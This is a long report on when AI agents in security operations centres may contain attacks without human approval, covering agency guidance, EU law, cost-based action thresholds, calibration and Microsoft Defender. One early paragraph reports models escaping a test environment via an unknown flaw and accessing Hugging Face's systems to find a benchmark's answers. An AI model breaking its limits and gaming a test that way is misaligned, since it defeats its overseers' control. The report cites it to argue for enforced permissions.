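In the same list, the directorate also calls for human approval of "state-changing actions", which would cover every containment action, including the small reversible ones. The two recommendations are consistent only if approval in advance counts as human approval. The directorate probably means this but does not say so, and a SOC that relies on this reading should record who approved which actions.

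On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement responding to a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment. While trying to complete a benchmark of hacking ability, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is poor evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would do this. It does show that a capable agent may work around a limit that keeps it from its goal. A SOC should therefore enforce an agent's limits through permissions that the agent cannot change.

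The directorate still expects agents to become a powerful aid to defenders. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, with approval points for riskier actions and a way to halt the agent. This guidance does not discuss containment specifically, so the conditions in the *Opportunities* paper remain the directorate's most direct advice on it.

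### AI that affects physical processes

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as a furnace or a water pump. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The agencies write that large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information.

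The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved. One reason they give is that an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. The usual argument that AI is needed for speed is therefore weaker in a factory, where a conventional controller with fixed logic may be faster and more predictable.

Where AI controls equipment directly, CISA and its partners warn that a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend safety limits and readings from other sensors that prompt a person to step in. If the AI system's output falls below set standards, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff therefore need to keep practising the manual skills that automation would otherwise erode.

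They also prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system standing access to that network. An agent connected this way could warn the SOC about an attack on a furnace controller but could not isolate the controller.

The principles do not rule out autonomous defence, which the agencies list among the systems found on business networks. It is less clear how they apply when a SOC agent on the office network sends an order to a factory switch, because the agent sits outside the OT network but its order can cut an operator off from a furnace. A SOC that follows the spirit of the principles would treat this as a decision about a physical process and require approval from someone who runs the plant.

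### How the agencies answer the need for speed

Approval takes time, and the fastest intruder CrowdStrike has recorded moved to a second system in 27 seconds. The agencies behind the May guidance recognise that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, but they treat this as a reason for caution. In effect, they accept that a SOC will contain some attacks more slowly in return for fewer harmful mistakes by agents.

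The Australian *Opportunities* paper offers a better answer for small actions, which is to have people approve them before an attack begins. This works for isolating an ordinary laptop, but less well for a shared server that ransomware is encrypting. The server's owner could technically give prior approval a month in advance, but would not have seen the evidence from the night of the attack, and checking that evidence is much of the purpose of an approval gate.

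None of the agencies specifies how long an agent should wait for a reviewer's answer. They also rely on reviewers to catch errors, although the Australian Signals Directorate itself warns of overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue". Their advice is most useful for deciding which actions can run automatically. For an urgent action that is hard to undo, the organisation still has to choose between the risk of waiting and the risk of acting without approval.

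### When the EU AI Act treats a security tool as high-risk

The AI Act sets binding rules for those who supply and use AI systems in the EU. It allows high-risk systems but sets extra requirements for them, including human oversight under Article 14. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its intended use or because it is part of certain regulated products.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out three conditions a system must meet to fall under the critical infrastructure use in Annex III. It must be a safety component, it must help to run road traffic, digital infrastructure or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as critical. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but a recital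 guides how courts read the law and doesn't create rules.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the recital. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft places cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks outside the high-risk category, but includes systems that look for anomalies in grid data to monitor load, stability or shutdown procedures. Two tools could therefore analyse similar data but be classified differently because of their purpose. An ordinary SOC tool would stay outside the category, even at a power company.

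A containment agent that can cut off a water pump's controller is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property. Yet under the amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as mistakenly isolating the controller might. This clause probably limits an exemption for convenience and efficiency tools and leaves recital 55 intact, but the wording is unclear. The Commission published its draft on 19 May, before the amendments became law.

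Security software can also come under the employment part of Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or inform decisions about dismissal. A detector that looks for stolen passwords has a different purpose, but a product that rates each employee's reliability to find disloyal staff is much closer to that description. Suppliers can normally exempt a listed system that does only narrow or preparatory work, but not one that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate their behaviour or other personal traits. The law firm Faegre Drinker identifies monitoring tools that score behaviour as a particular concern.

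A high-risk system remains high-risk when an approval gate is added. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose. A supplier also cannot avoid the category by splitting the work between one agent that scores employees and another that acts on the score, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system.

The exclusion for cybersecurity does not clearly extend to regulated products. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), cybersecurity AI could be high-risk under the draft's rules for regulated products, depending on its influence over hazardous processes. Security software built into a medical device might therefore be high-risk even if the hospital's own SOC tool is not.

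Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action, so an agent that acts first could comply if someone can intervene in time to prevent serious harm.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendments moved their start date for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. McCann FitzGerald adds that listed systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An agent may soon lose that exemption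 if its supplier regularly replaces the underlying model.

The amended Article 4 already applies to ordinary SOC tools. It requires suppliers and users of any AI system to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. A SOC could meet part of this duty by teaching analysts when its agent tends to be wrong.

### Disabling a worker's account under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an AI agent disables an employee's account without human approval, the decision meets the first condition, so whether Article 22 applies usually depends on how serious the effect is.

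A short lockout probably falls below that level. If the agent disables the finance employee's account at two in the morning and the help desk restores it by nine, the employee loses little and keeps their job and pay. The case changes if the lockout lasts for weeks, costs an hourly worker their shifts or leads directly to a suspension for suspected theft. For someone who gets all their work through an app, losing the account can cut off their income at once. Disabling a service account would not normally raise this question.

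An analyst's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the analyst really considers the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, after finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. An employer could be in a similar position if its analyst approves every lockout within seconds without opening the evidence.

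Article 22 of the GDPR allows significant automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent is hard to rely on at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. An employer might argue that its employment contracts depend on secure accounts, but it would have to show that the automatic lockout was necessary. That is easier to show for an attack that takes seconds than for one that has lasted weeks.

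An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the worker ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A lockout can disable both email and chat, so the SOC needs a phone line or desk that a locked-out worker can reach, staffed by someone with the authority to restore the account.

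## How to set the threshold for acting, asking or waiting

Government guidance lets small, reversible actions run automatically when the evidence is clear, but it does not define "clear" numerically. A SOC can calculate an action threshold for each kind of action and target from how much harm each possible mistake would do. Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

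### Acting without a reviewer

Suppose an agent must either isolate a computer now or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that a suspected attack is real, L the loss that isolation would prevent if it is, and D the cost of the disruption if it isn't.

Isolation is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Leaving the computer alone has an expected cost of pL. Isolation is cheaper when (1 − p)D < pL. Adding pD to both sides gives D < p(D + L), so the agent should act when

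p > D/(D + L)

If missing an attack and wrongly isolating a computer do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5. If missing an attack does 25 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/26, or about 4%, and isolating a computer that is probably clean is justified when the probability of an attack is above that level. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where refusing a large card payment can be rational even if the payment is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so a SOC does not need to estimate their absolute sizes.

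Both costs must use the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a published set of loan data, which included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A SOC could make a similar mistake by counting the interruption from isolating a server only when the alert is false, because isolation interrupts work even when the attack is real. If the interruption costs 200,000 and isolation prevents 700,000 of damage, L is the difference, 500,000.

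L is also smaller than the full damage of an attack. *Cost Factors and Metrics*, a text on intrusion detection, defines damage cost as the harm an attack does when detection is unavailable or ineffective. In the finance case, some of the files have already gone by the time an agent isolates the file server, and isolation cannot avert that loss.

### Adding a reviewer

The agent can also ask a person. Suppose a review costs h and the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes. The attack continues during the review, and a fraction λ of L is lost before the reviewer answers.

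| Choice | Cost if the attack is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | D | (1 − p)D |
| Ask | h + λL | h | h + pλL |
| Do nothing | L | 0 | pL |

Acting at once beats asking when (1 − p)D < h + pλL. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (D − h)/(D + λL)

Asking beats doing nothing when h + pλL < pL, which gives

p > h/((1 − λ)L)

Between these two thresholds lies a middle band in which the agent should ask. The band disappears when reviews are too expensive or too slow. At p = D/(D + L), acting and doing nothing both cost DL/(D + L), and this is where a reviewer is most useful. Asking at that point costs h + λDL/(D + L). It is therefore never the best choice if

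h ≥ (1 − λ)DL/(D + L)

When a review costs more than the disruption it might prevent, the agent should go back to the rule for deciding without a reviewer. Suppose that wrongly revoking an employee's session costs 20 in lost time and a review costs 50. Suppose also that correctly revoking a session averts only 1,000 in damage, because an intruder with the password can sign in again. The agent should then revoke the session whenever p exceeds 20/1,020, or about 2%, and should never ask for a review.

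### A laptop and a server

The figures below are invented, in any currency, with a review costing 50 in every row.

| Target | D | L | λ | Ask above | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 2,000 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Server, slow attack | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| Server, fast attack | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |

For the laptop, the threshold for acting is 1,950/12,000, or about 0.16. Without a reviewer, it would be 2,000/52,000, or about 0.04. A reviewer raises the threshold because an agent that is unsure can ask, instead of having to either isolate the laptop or ignore the alert.

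The server's threshold is about four times as high as the laptop's because disrupting the server costs 100 times as much, while the averted loss is only ten times as large. If both were larger by the same factor, the two thresholds would be almost equal.

Only the speed of the attack changes in the last row. When 80% of the avoidable loss occurs during the review, the threshold for isolating the server falls from 0.67 to 0.33. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.5 should therefore ask before isolating the server during a slow theft of files, but isolate it without asking if ransomware is spreading. A slow reviewer has the same effect as a fast attack, so the right threshold may be lower at night if reviews take longer then.

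The thresholds for asking are tiny because a review cost of 50 is very small compared with the possible loss. If the agent applied the laptop's figures literally, it would send an analyst every alert with more than about a 1 in 800 chance of being real, and few SOCs could read them all. The true cost of a review includes the neglect of other cases, so h rises as the queue grows. At h = 500, the agent should ask about the laptop only if the probability that the alert is real is above 0.0125, and act at once if it is above 0.125.

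### Why most alerts are false

A detector that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one in every 10,000 events is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. A million events then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 90. The other 999,900 events produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts are real, so precision is about 8%.

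Ignoring how rare attacks are in such a calculation is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) illustrated it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day and each left traces in ten records, 20 of the million records would belong to attacks. Even if the detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be. Axelsson called the starting figures subjective, and network monitoring has changed a lot since 1999, but the same arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare.

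Reducing false alarms raises precision far more than improving detection does. In the first example, catching every attack would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 47%. To reach the server's threshold of 0.67, the detector would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 22, to about 45 per million events.

At 8%, an alert about the laptop falls in the middle band, so the agent should ask. If no reviewer were available, 8% would be enough to isolate the laptop but not the server, whose threshold without a reviewer is 29%. The 8% is an average over all alerts. The agent should assign a higher probability to an unfamiliar sign-in followed by bulk copying than to the sign-in alone, and estimating that difference is a large part of its job.

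### When a stated confidence can stand for p

An AI model can attach a number to its verdict, such as 0.9 for "malicious", but that number can stand for p only if it is calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration to mean that a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. If an agent gives 100 alerts a 0.9 probability of being malicious, about 90 of them should be malicious. Calibration alone does not make an agent useful, because an agent that assigned 8% to every alert in the example above would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one alert from another.

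AI agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for looking up evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident because search results are noisy. An agent that looks up a suspicious address in threat reports may be overconfident for the same reason.

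An overconfident agent can still rank cases well by their chance of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to state their confidence. All three overstated the chance of success, but the scores helped separate likely successes from likely failures. The scores need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities.

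A SOC can recalibrate an agent using its own closed cases. Suppose the agent gave 200 past alerts a score of about 0.9, and investigation showed that 60 were real. The SOC should then read a score of 0.9 as p = 0.3, give or take about six percentage points for chance. That is still high enough to justify isolating the laptop. For the server in a slow attack, isolating at p = 0.3 has an expected cost of 140,000, while asking costs about 30,000. If the SOC treated the 0.9 as a true probability and isolated the server, it would lose about 110,000 more on average than if it asked.

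A SOC has to recalibrate its model again when the share of real attacks changes. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability for a new base rate, and the correction is easiest in odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events might give an alert a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one alert in 20 is real where the SOC uses the model, the odds before seeing the evidence are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. The correction assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same as they did in training, which stops being true when intruders change their methods.

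Training can also improve the agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In two text-based game environments, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. A test on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive. A SOC would still have to check the trained agent against the SOC's own cases.

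In one simulation, using an AI model's stated confidence as the threshold sped up containment but left more attacks uncontained. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) fed a model's verdicts on 73 attack cases into a simulator. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 cases, with a median time to containment of 28.7 minutes. Under an automatic policy, the system isolated a machine or account whenever the model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed every alert the model called benign, and sent the rest to a person. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, but the SOC contained only 17 cases.

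The automatic policy took 16 containment actions a day, of which 2 were wrong. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 cut this to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were wrong, so the stricter setting stopped more correct actions than wrong ones. About 91% of the remaining actions were right, compared with the 95% or more expected if the confidence scores were calibrated. The run lasted only two days, so chance could explain that gap.

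Wrongly closing alerts probably did more damage than wrongly isolating machines. With the figures from the laptop example, an agent should close an alert without asking only if the chance of an attack is below about 0.1%. If a model gives an alert an 80% chance of being benign, the remaining 20% chance of an attack is high enough to justify isolating the laptop at once. A SOC that sets a strict threshold for containment but none for closing alerts has no safeguard against dismissing real attacks.

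### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject doubtful cases instead of classifying them. Rejecting more cases reduces the system's mistakes on the rest.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of d to declining to answer. The system answers "no attack" if p, the probability of an attack, is below d and "attack" if p is above 1 − d. It declines in between, so if d is 0.1, it declines when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. It never declines when d exceeds 0.5, because choosing the more likely answer has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

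This is the simplest form of the rule with a reviewer, where D = L = 1, h = d and λ = 0. It assumes that both mistakes cost the same and that nothing is lost during the review. Neither assumption suits a SOC, and the second matters more. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents and derives a threshold of 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. With the laptop's figures, this is 1 − 50/2,000, or 0.975. Allowing for the 20% of the avoidable loss that occurs during the review lowers the threshold to 0.16.

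All these rules depend on accurate probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a consistent bias in an agent's estimates raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it further. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. For a SOC, this supports setting separate thresholds for containing and for closing, each based on past cases.

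### Deciding when to respond

The calculations so far treat each alert as a single decision, but an agent can also wait half a minute and look again. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is wasteful when attacks are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats the timing of a response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender watches uncertain evidence and must choose the best moment to act. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and updates its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way. It then either keeps watching or takes the next action on a fixed list. The first action revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses,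 and the third blocks all incoming traffic, which shuts out every customer as well as the intruder.

Suppose the belief is 5% and a burst of alerts arrives that is ten times as likely during an intrusion as in normal use. In the model, a new intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each step, so the belief first rises to about 6%. The burst then multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the belief to about 39%. Half a minute with few alerts would bring it down again.

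Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy has a threshold for each number of actions remaining, and that the threshold never falls as the actions run out. The defender should act when its belief reaches the current threshold. For example, the threshold might be 0.4 with three actions left, 0.6 with two and 0.8 with one. An action used on a false alarm cannot be used on a real attack, so the defender should want stronger evidence before using the last one. The last action in this model is also the most disruptive, so the result does not show how much of any rise comes from scarcity alone.

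The proof assumes that the defender knows how alerts are distributed in normal use and during an intrusion, and that heavier alert traffic points more strongly to an intrusion. An intruder who switches off logging breaks the second assumption, because a lack of alerts then suggests an intrusion. The proof also assumes that the intruder starts at a random time and follows a fixed sequence of steps. The defender's actions come in a fixed order, so the defender learns only when to take them. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that fixing the intruder's behaviour and the order of the defender's actions limits the practical use of the result.

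The learned thresholds were tested on an emulated network of 31 devices against three attackers of increasing skill. They performed almost as well as an ideal defender that knew when the intrusion began, and in simulation they did better than a method with a single threshold of 0.75. They worked less well against the two more skilled attackers, who triggered alerts much like those from normal traffic, and the defender more often acted before any intrusion had started.

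In the later game, from *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023), the attacker can adapt. The attacker sees everything the defender sees and the defender's past actions, and chooses when to begin the intrusion and when to leave. Against any given attacker strategy, the defender still has a best response based on thresholds in its belief that an intrusion is under way. Under mild conditions, the attacker's best response also uses thresholds. The attacker holds off while the defender is likely to act, and leaves once that likelihood becomes too high.

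The game assumes that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker adapts only its timing and follows a fixed plan once inside. In general, the stable solution may require both sides to act partly at random, so that neither can exploit the other's habits. Such randomness would be awkward to write into a grant, because an accountable person would have to explain why the agent isolated one server and left a similar one alone.

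### Guessed costs, shared errors and adapting attackers

The thresholds are calculated from costs that are guesses, so they are imprecise. If the loss averted by isolating the laptop is 5,000 instead of 50,000, the threshold for acting rises from 0.16 to 0.65, and if the loss is 500,000, it falls to 0.02. A SOC that can't narrow this range could let the agent act alone only above 0.65, where acting at once is right for every loss in the range, and have it ask about less certain cases.

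Medicine has the same difficulty. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment should begin. Calculations based on harms and benefits gave 2–3%, while doctors asked for their own threshold said 20–50%. The doctors' figure may be higher because they consider it worse to harm a patient with unnecessary treatment than to leave a patient to be harmed by the disease. The calculations may also omit real burdens, such as pressure on a clinic.

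A SOC is likely to find a similar gap, because people notice a wrongly isolated server at once and blame somebody for it, while an attack that the SOC failed to stop may go unnoticed for weeks. The calculation still helps make such judgements explicit. If a system owner insists on 95% certainty before an agent isolates the server without waiting for a reviewer, the formula implies that waiting would cost only about 10,000 in a real attack. The owner can then say whether that figure is believable.

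Errors are also often connected. Suppose an alert has an 8% probability of being a real attack, and a second signal arrives that is 50 times as likely during an attack as in normal use. If the two are independent, the probability rises to 82%, which is high enough to isolate the server. If the second signal is only another agent's reading of the same misleading log entry, the probability is still 8%. At 8%, isolating the server has an expected cost of about 183,000, compared with about 8,300 for asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists this kind of false consensus among the sources of uncertainty in multi-agent systems, and suggests weighting claims, using an arbiter or keeping dissenting views on record.

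Connected errors also affect many machines at once. If an agent isolates 400 laptops, each with a 30% chance of being under attack, it will be wrong about 280 of them on average. The actual number will be close to 280 if the errors are independent, but if all 400 alerts come from one new detection rule, there may be a 70% chance that every isolation is wrong. The average is the same in both cases, but most organisations would consider losing 400 laptops in a morning more than 400 times as bad as losing one.

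Intruders can also exploit a threshold. One who copies files slowly may keep the probability below it. Another may make healthy machines look infected so that the agent does the damage by isolating them. In either case, past cases become a poor guide to p.

### Limits on the number of actions

A cap on the number of actions limits disruption even when p is wrong. If an agent may isolate five laptops an hour before it must ask, the disruption from wrong isolations cannot exceed 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 in that hour. This holds whether the errors come from a faulty rule, an overconfident model or an intruder planting false evidence.

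The thresholds only partly justify such a limit. Suppose 400 laptop alerts share one cause, so that they are either all real or all false, and one review settles them all. If wrongly isolating all 400 laptops costs 400 times as much as wrongly isolating one, the threshold for acting is about 0.17, almost the same as for a single laptop. But losing 400 laptops may close the office. If the disruption then costs 4 million instead of 800,000, the threshold rises to 4 million divided by 8 million, or 0.5, but an agent that judges each laptop separately would still use 0.16.

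The proper remedy would be a threshold that rises with each isolation, like the one Hammar and Stadler found for a defender running out of actions. A fixed limit on isolations is cruder. The threshold stays at 0.16 for the first five laptops, after which the agent may not act alone. But a fixed limit is easier to enforce and explain, and it doesn't require estimating how closely the errors are connected.

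The limit is expensive when the attack is real. If 400 laptops are under attack and the agent stops at five, the other 395 wait for a reviewer. Each loses 20% of 50,000 in the meantime, for a total of nearly 4 million. An intruder who knows the limit could also use it up by setting off five false alarms on unimportant laptops before attacking a sixth. A SOC can reduce both risks by alerting a person before the agent reaches its limit and by setting separate limits for different groups of machines.

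### Stricter thresholds for critical machines

The formula already gives the server a higher threshold than the laptop when reviews are quick. A SOC can add a further margin for errors in p. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a design for detecting ransomware, requires a higher risk score and lower uncertainty for automatic containment than for escalation. A risk score of 0.9 might trigger automatic containment if it is based on plentiful, consistent evidence, but would go to an analyst if it came from a few unusual records. The design uses simple fixed limits so that people can read and audit them.

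*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of example rules for AI agents and playbooks, uses lists instead of probabilities to protect critical machines. An agent may isolate a computer after a high-confidence alert if Google's threat intelligence service also shows more than ten malicious reports for the file. It must not isolate any machine on a list of essential servers, such as domain controllers, and it needs an analyst's approval to isolate anything tagged as production or high-value. Similar rules prevent important service accounts and administrators' accounts from being disabled automatically. The report count is easy to check, but it isn't the probability that the file is malicious, and several reports may repeat one original mistake.

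A list of machines that the agent must never isolate works like a threshold of 1 for those machines. It protects against errors in p, in the costs and in the agent's reasoning, as long as the list is complete and current. It also depends on a person answering before much is lost. For the server in the fast attack, where the threshold is 0.33, making the agent ask when it is rightly 90% sure raises the expected cost from 20,000 to about 360,000.

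## How deployed products decide to contain an attack automatically

The product's maker usually sets the threshold for automatic containment, and the SOC decides only which machines and accounts to exempt. Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft's Defender security suite works this way. In late 2025, Microsoft said that the feature had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months".

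### From scattered signals to one decision

Microsoft describes three stages in Defender's automatic containment of an attack. Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies which accounts and computers the attacker controls and is using to spread. Finally, it contains them through the Microsoft product that manages each one.

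In the finance case, the unfamiliar sign-in and the burst of file reading would each be weak evidence alone, but together they show one account going from the remote-access gateway to the file server and copying what it finds. Defender makes this judgement with several kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks, small language models and graph models, which represent the links between accounts and machines. Microsoft trains them partly on its customers' past incidents. Defender then picks its response from a fixed list of containment actions.

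Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on the direct-selling company QNET. Two detectors raised alerts in the same second, and Defender spent the next 102 seconds correlating them and choosing a response. It found malicious code running on one computer and no sign of spread, so it chose to isolate that computer. Starting the response took another 14 seconds and completing it took 12, for a total of 128 seconds by Microsoft's count. That is too slow for the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded, but far quicker than the 29-minute average. The count starts at the first alert and, according to the timeline, the user had opened the malicious file sometime in the previous hour.

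### What each action reaches

Defender's four main containment actions have similar names but work in different places.

| Action | Where Defender enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable user | In the organisation's directory | New sign-ins to everything that relies on the directory | Files and programs on the employee's own computer |
| Contain user | On each computer that Defender protects | The account's access to those computers and their files | The account itself, which stays enabled elsewhere |
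| Contain device | On the other computers that Defender protects | Traffic between them and the suspect machine | The suspect machine's traffic with everything else |
| Isolate device | On the suspect machine | Nearly all of its network traffic | Its connection to Defender, and any exceptions the customer has set |

In the finance case, containing the user would keep the intruder out of the file server if Defender protects the server. The employee could still open online email and report the problem, but the intruder could open the email too. Disabling the user would shut both of them out.

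Disabling an account can also fail for mundane reasons. Defender can disable an account in a company's own Windows directory only if there is a sensor on the domain controller. Microsoft warns that scripts which regularly re-enable the accounts of all active employees could let an intruder back in during the attack.

Containing a suspect device works even if it has no Defender sensor, because protected devices on the same network block communication with it. They continue to block it if it changes its network address, My TechDecisions reported. But containing a laptop in a café would achieve little if no other device on the network is protected, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026). Isolation works anywhere, because the laptop's own sensor enforces it.

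In May 2026, Microsoft introduced a preview of automatic isolation for workstations only. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the isolation ends automatically after a defined period, and an operator can release the machine sooner. A time limit reduces the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, but it could also return an infected workstation to the network before anyone has examined it.

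### Narrower containment for critical servers

On the most critical servers, Defender limits the network functions an attacker is using and keeps the essential ones running, according to *Automatic attack disruption* on Microsoft's blog (AvivSharon, 2025). This method covers domain controllers and the servers that assign network addresses or look up domain names.

Defender also acts on weaker signals when they come from critical servers. These servers have less routine activity than other machines, so an alert on one is more likely to be real, according to *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (DorFenigshtein, 2025). The narrower action also supports a lower threshold. In the earlier example, a server that cost 200,000 to disrupt had a threshold of 29% without a reviewer. If a partial block cost 20,000 and still averted a loss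 of 500,000, the threshold would fall to about 4%.

DorFenigshtein credits this approach with disrupting attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered it and, in another 40%, with catching kinds of attack that Defender had previously missed. The post includes no false containment rate for these servers, where a mistake could do the most harm.

### What the 99% figure measures

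Microsoft claims "a confidence level of 99% or higher based on real production data" for containment actions. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so at most one containment in 100 should be a mistake.

Microsoft tests each detector in audit mode, where it runs but does not contain attacks, and then releases it gradually if it meets Microsoft's quality requirements. After release, Microsoft's experts review disruptions and watch for anomalies. To decide which detections were correct, Microsoft combines the output of machine learning models, signals from several products and classification by experts. Some of the evidence Microsoft uses to grade a detector may therefore resemble the evidence that triggered it, and both could be wrong for the same reason.

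The 99.99% figure that sometimes appears in press reports comes from a June 2025 post in which Microsoft wrote that disruption waits for "above 99.99% confidence in the presence of a cyberattack". In later statements, Microsoft gives 99%. The two figures may measure different things, because an attack can be present while the account that Defender contains is innocent. The difference matters at Microsoft's scale. Across half a million disabled accounts, 99% precision would allow up to 5,000 mistakes, and 99.99% would allow up to 50. The 99% figure is safer to use because Microsoft has defined it.

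A precision of 99% is also different from an action threshold of 99%, because precision is an average. Suppose Defender acts in 100 cases, assigning a 99.9% probability of an attack to 95 of them and 85% to the other five. If those probabilities are accurate, its precision is about 99.2%, even though five of the actions fell well below a 99% threshold. The precision figure therefore doesn't assure a system owner that Defender will be at least 99% certain before it acts on a particular server.

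Precision does not account for missed attacks. A detector that acts 100 times and is right 99 times is 99% precise whether there were 99 attacks or 10,000. Late containment also counts as a success. In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the first malicious action by a stolen account exposed all the credentials in the company's directory. Defender later blocked an administrator's account, but too late to keep the intruder from gaining a path to control of the whole network.

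*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) found a similar gap in a laboratory. The researchers repeatedly attacked a network of eight machines with an automated hacking tool. The tool used many accounts, including administrators' accounts, but Defender contained essentially only the one through which the tool first got in. The result shows that Defender can contain one account and leave others that the attacker is using, but it does not give a general rate of missed accounts. Both researchers work for the company that sells the tool, and a small laboratory lacks the ordinary activity that Defender normally monitors.

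### When a correct decision does harm

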